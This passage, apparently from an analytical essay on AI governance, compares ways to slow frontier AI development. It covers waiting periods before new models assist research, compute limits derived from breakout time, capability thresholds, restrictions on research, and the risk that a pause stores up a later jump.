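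The wait matters more as that cycle gets faster. Suppose a laboratory takes 100 days to train a model, and the model then takes 30 days to prepare its successor. A 90-day wait stretches each generation from 130 days to at most 220. If AI cuts the two steps to 20 and 10 days, the wait stretches each generation from 30 days to at most 120. The delay would be shorter in both cases because staff and older models can keep working. AI Futures Project makes the same point about its stricter version, in which only models at least nine months old may help with AI research. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself quickly might accept such a rule because, if they are right, it would slow research only a little.

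A waiting period doesn't limit training compute. In the running example, a rival could redirect every chip, finish a run of 10^28 FLOP on day 145 and still comply with the waiting rule. It would break the rule only by using the new model too early, which takes no new chips and leaves nothing for a satellite to see. If the other side needs 60 days to respond, then even if it detects the breach immediately, a 60-day wait will be over by the time it responds. Two rivals could use a waiting rule only if monitors could block the forbidden use in advance, or if each expected the other to answer a breach by dropping its own wait next time.

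Outsiders can't yet check even the voluntary version. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical piece in Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. Evaluators inside the company could check both the dates and what is counted as safety work. But according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, laboratories have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the laboratories have trade secrets to protect.

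According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A 90-day wait that only American companies observed could therefore shrink their lead over China by a quarter to a half. Some American politicians think such a delay would achieve too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

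### Working backwards from breakout time

Negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal aimed for a breakout time of at least a year, meaning Iran would need at least that long to get enough material for a bomb. They then worked out how much uranium and how many centrifuges Iran could have. Negotiators using the same method for AI would start from the time the other side needs to detect a breach and respond, and then work out how many chips to allow.

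If a dangerous model takes D FLOP and the parties want a breakout time of B seconds, each may have at most

chips = D / (4 × 10^14 × B)

With D at 10^28, the limits would be:

| Breakout time | Chips allowed | Chips allowed once the same model needs a third of the FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.6 million | 530,000 |
| 1 year | 790,000 | 260,000 |
| 3 years | 260,000 | 90,000 |

The limit would apply to chips that a party could use for training at short notice. Chips in a neutral country, under seal or with links too slow for training would not count. Of the designs here, this one deals best with chips being switched from serving customers to training, because chips that could be switched quickly already count in full. Outsiders also have a better chance of checking this limit, because they can count chips more easily than they can classify research.

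But nobody knows D. If the true figure were a third of the estimate, a planned year would shrink to four months. The parties could allow for this by aiming at three years, but each rival in the running example could then keep only 13 per cent of its chips ready for training. Unlike enriched uranium, each stronger model can also speed up work on the next, so the last stretch may go faster than the first.

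A threshold based on what models can do would avoid having to estimate danger from FLOP. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, according to Diario TI. Regulators could stop a company from training or releasing a model above a set level of capability unless safety had improved to match, although the essay gives no values. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but they chose FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A capability test can stop a company from using a dangerous model but can't reliably stop it from making one, and by the time of the test, a rival that wants to cheat already has the model.

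### What would a limit cost science?

MIRI's drafters call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary. They exempt work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate models, and the technical body could approve some training runs above the ceiling for these purposes. Most hobbyists own far fewer than 16 H100s, so they would never need permission.

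The draft would still impose a wide burden, because it would stop work on better training methods and faster chips, which help every field that uses AI. It would also forbid teaching prohibited methods, so universities would have to check which parts of a machine learning course were legal. The drafters cite two precedents. A 1946 American law made information on nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone wrote it down, and at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, biologists agreed to avoid some dangerous experiments with DNA. The law is a weak precedent for AI because governments controlled most nuclear research from the beginning, whereas companies already employ most leading AI researchers. It is also unsettled whether the law's rule respects free speech, since the government dropped the case that might have decided it. Asilomar is a closer precedent, but its rules were voluntary and covered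 narrow kinds of experiment.

The other designs restrict science less. A cap of 20 per cent would leave a large company with plenty of compute for capabilities research. A waiting period delays the use of one assistant but doesn't forbid any experiments. But these designs also slow progress less, and they don't stop the improvements in algorithms that make a FLOP ceiling less effective over time. Keeping the ceiling effective requires restricting the research that outsiders find hardest to see.

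### Does a pause store up a later jump?

A limit on training compute doesn't stop developers from accumulating chips. Suppose the two rivals keep each training run within 10^27 FLOP for two years while their stocks grow from 2 million to 4 million H100-equivalents. On the day the limit ends, each can start a 100-day run of 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, 14 times as large as anything it has trained under the agreement. Without the limit, developers would have reached that size in smaller steps and learned from each.

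AI Futures Project warns that companies might also produce data during a pause on training and save it for later. Forbidden discoveries could add to the jump if researchers kept them secret until the ban ended.

The simplest remedy is to lift the limit in steps. If the ceiling doubled every three months, it would take about 11 months to rise 14-fold, and evaluators could study each new size of model before the next. A limit on new chips would also keep the backlog small, and MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council restrict production for a similar reason. But steps work only if the agreement ends by consent, because if it collapses, both sides can start their largest possible runs the same day.

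Another remedy is to let the ceiling rise throughout, at about the rate chips improve, so that no large backlog builds up. This conflicts with the remedy for better algorithms, which was to lower the ceiling every year. A government that wants slower progress can let the ceiling rise, but one that wants no progress beyond today's models has to lower it and accept a larger backlog.

People also disagree about when a slowdown is most useful. AI Futures Project points out that a constant cap on capabilities research gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, although the time would be more useful later, when the risks are greater and AI can help with safety research. MIRI's drafters reply that nobody can tell in advance when a model will become dangerous. They also argue that an early stop is easier to verify. Once developers have a model that can do AI research by itself,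 monitors have to watch how people use it as well as what they train, and any copy a rival has hidden can keep working during the pause.
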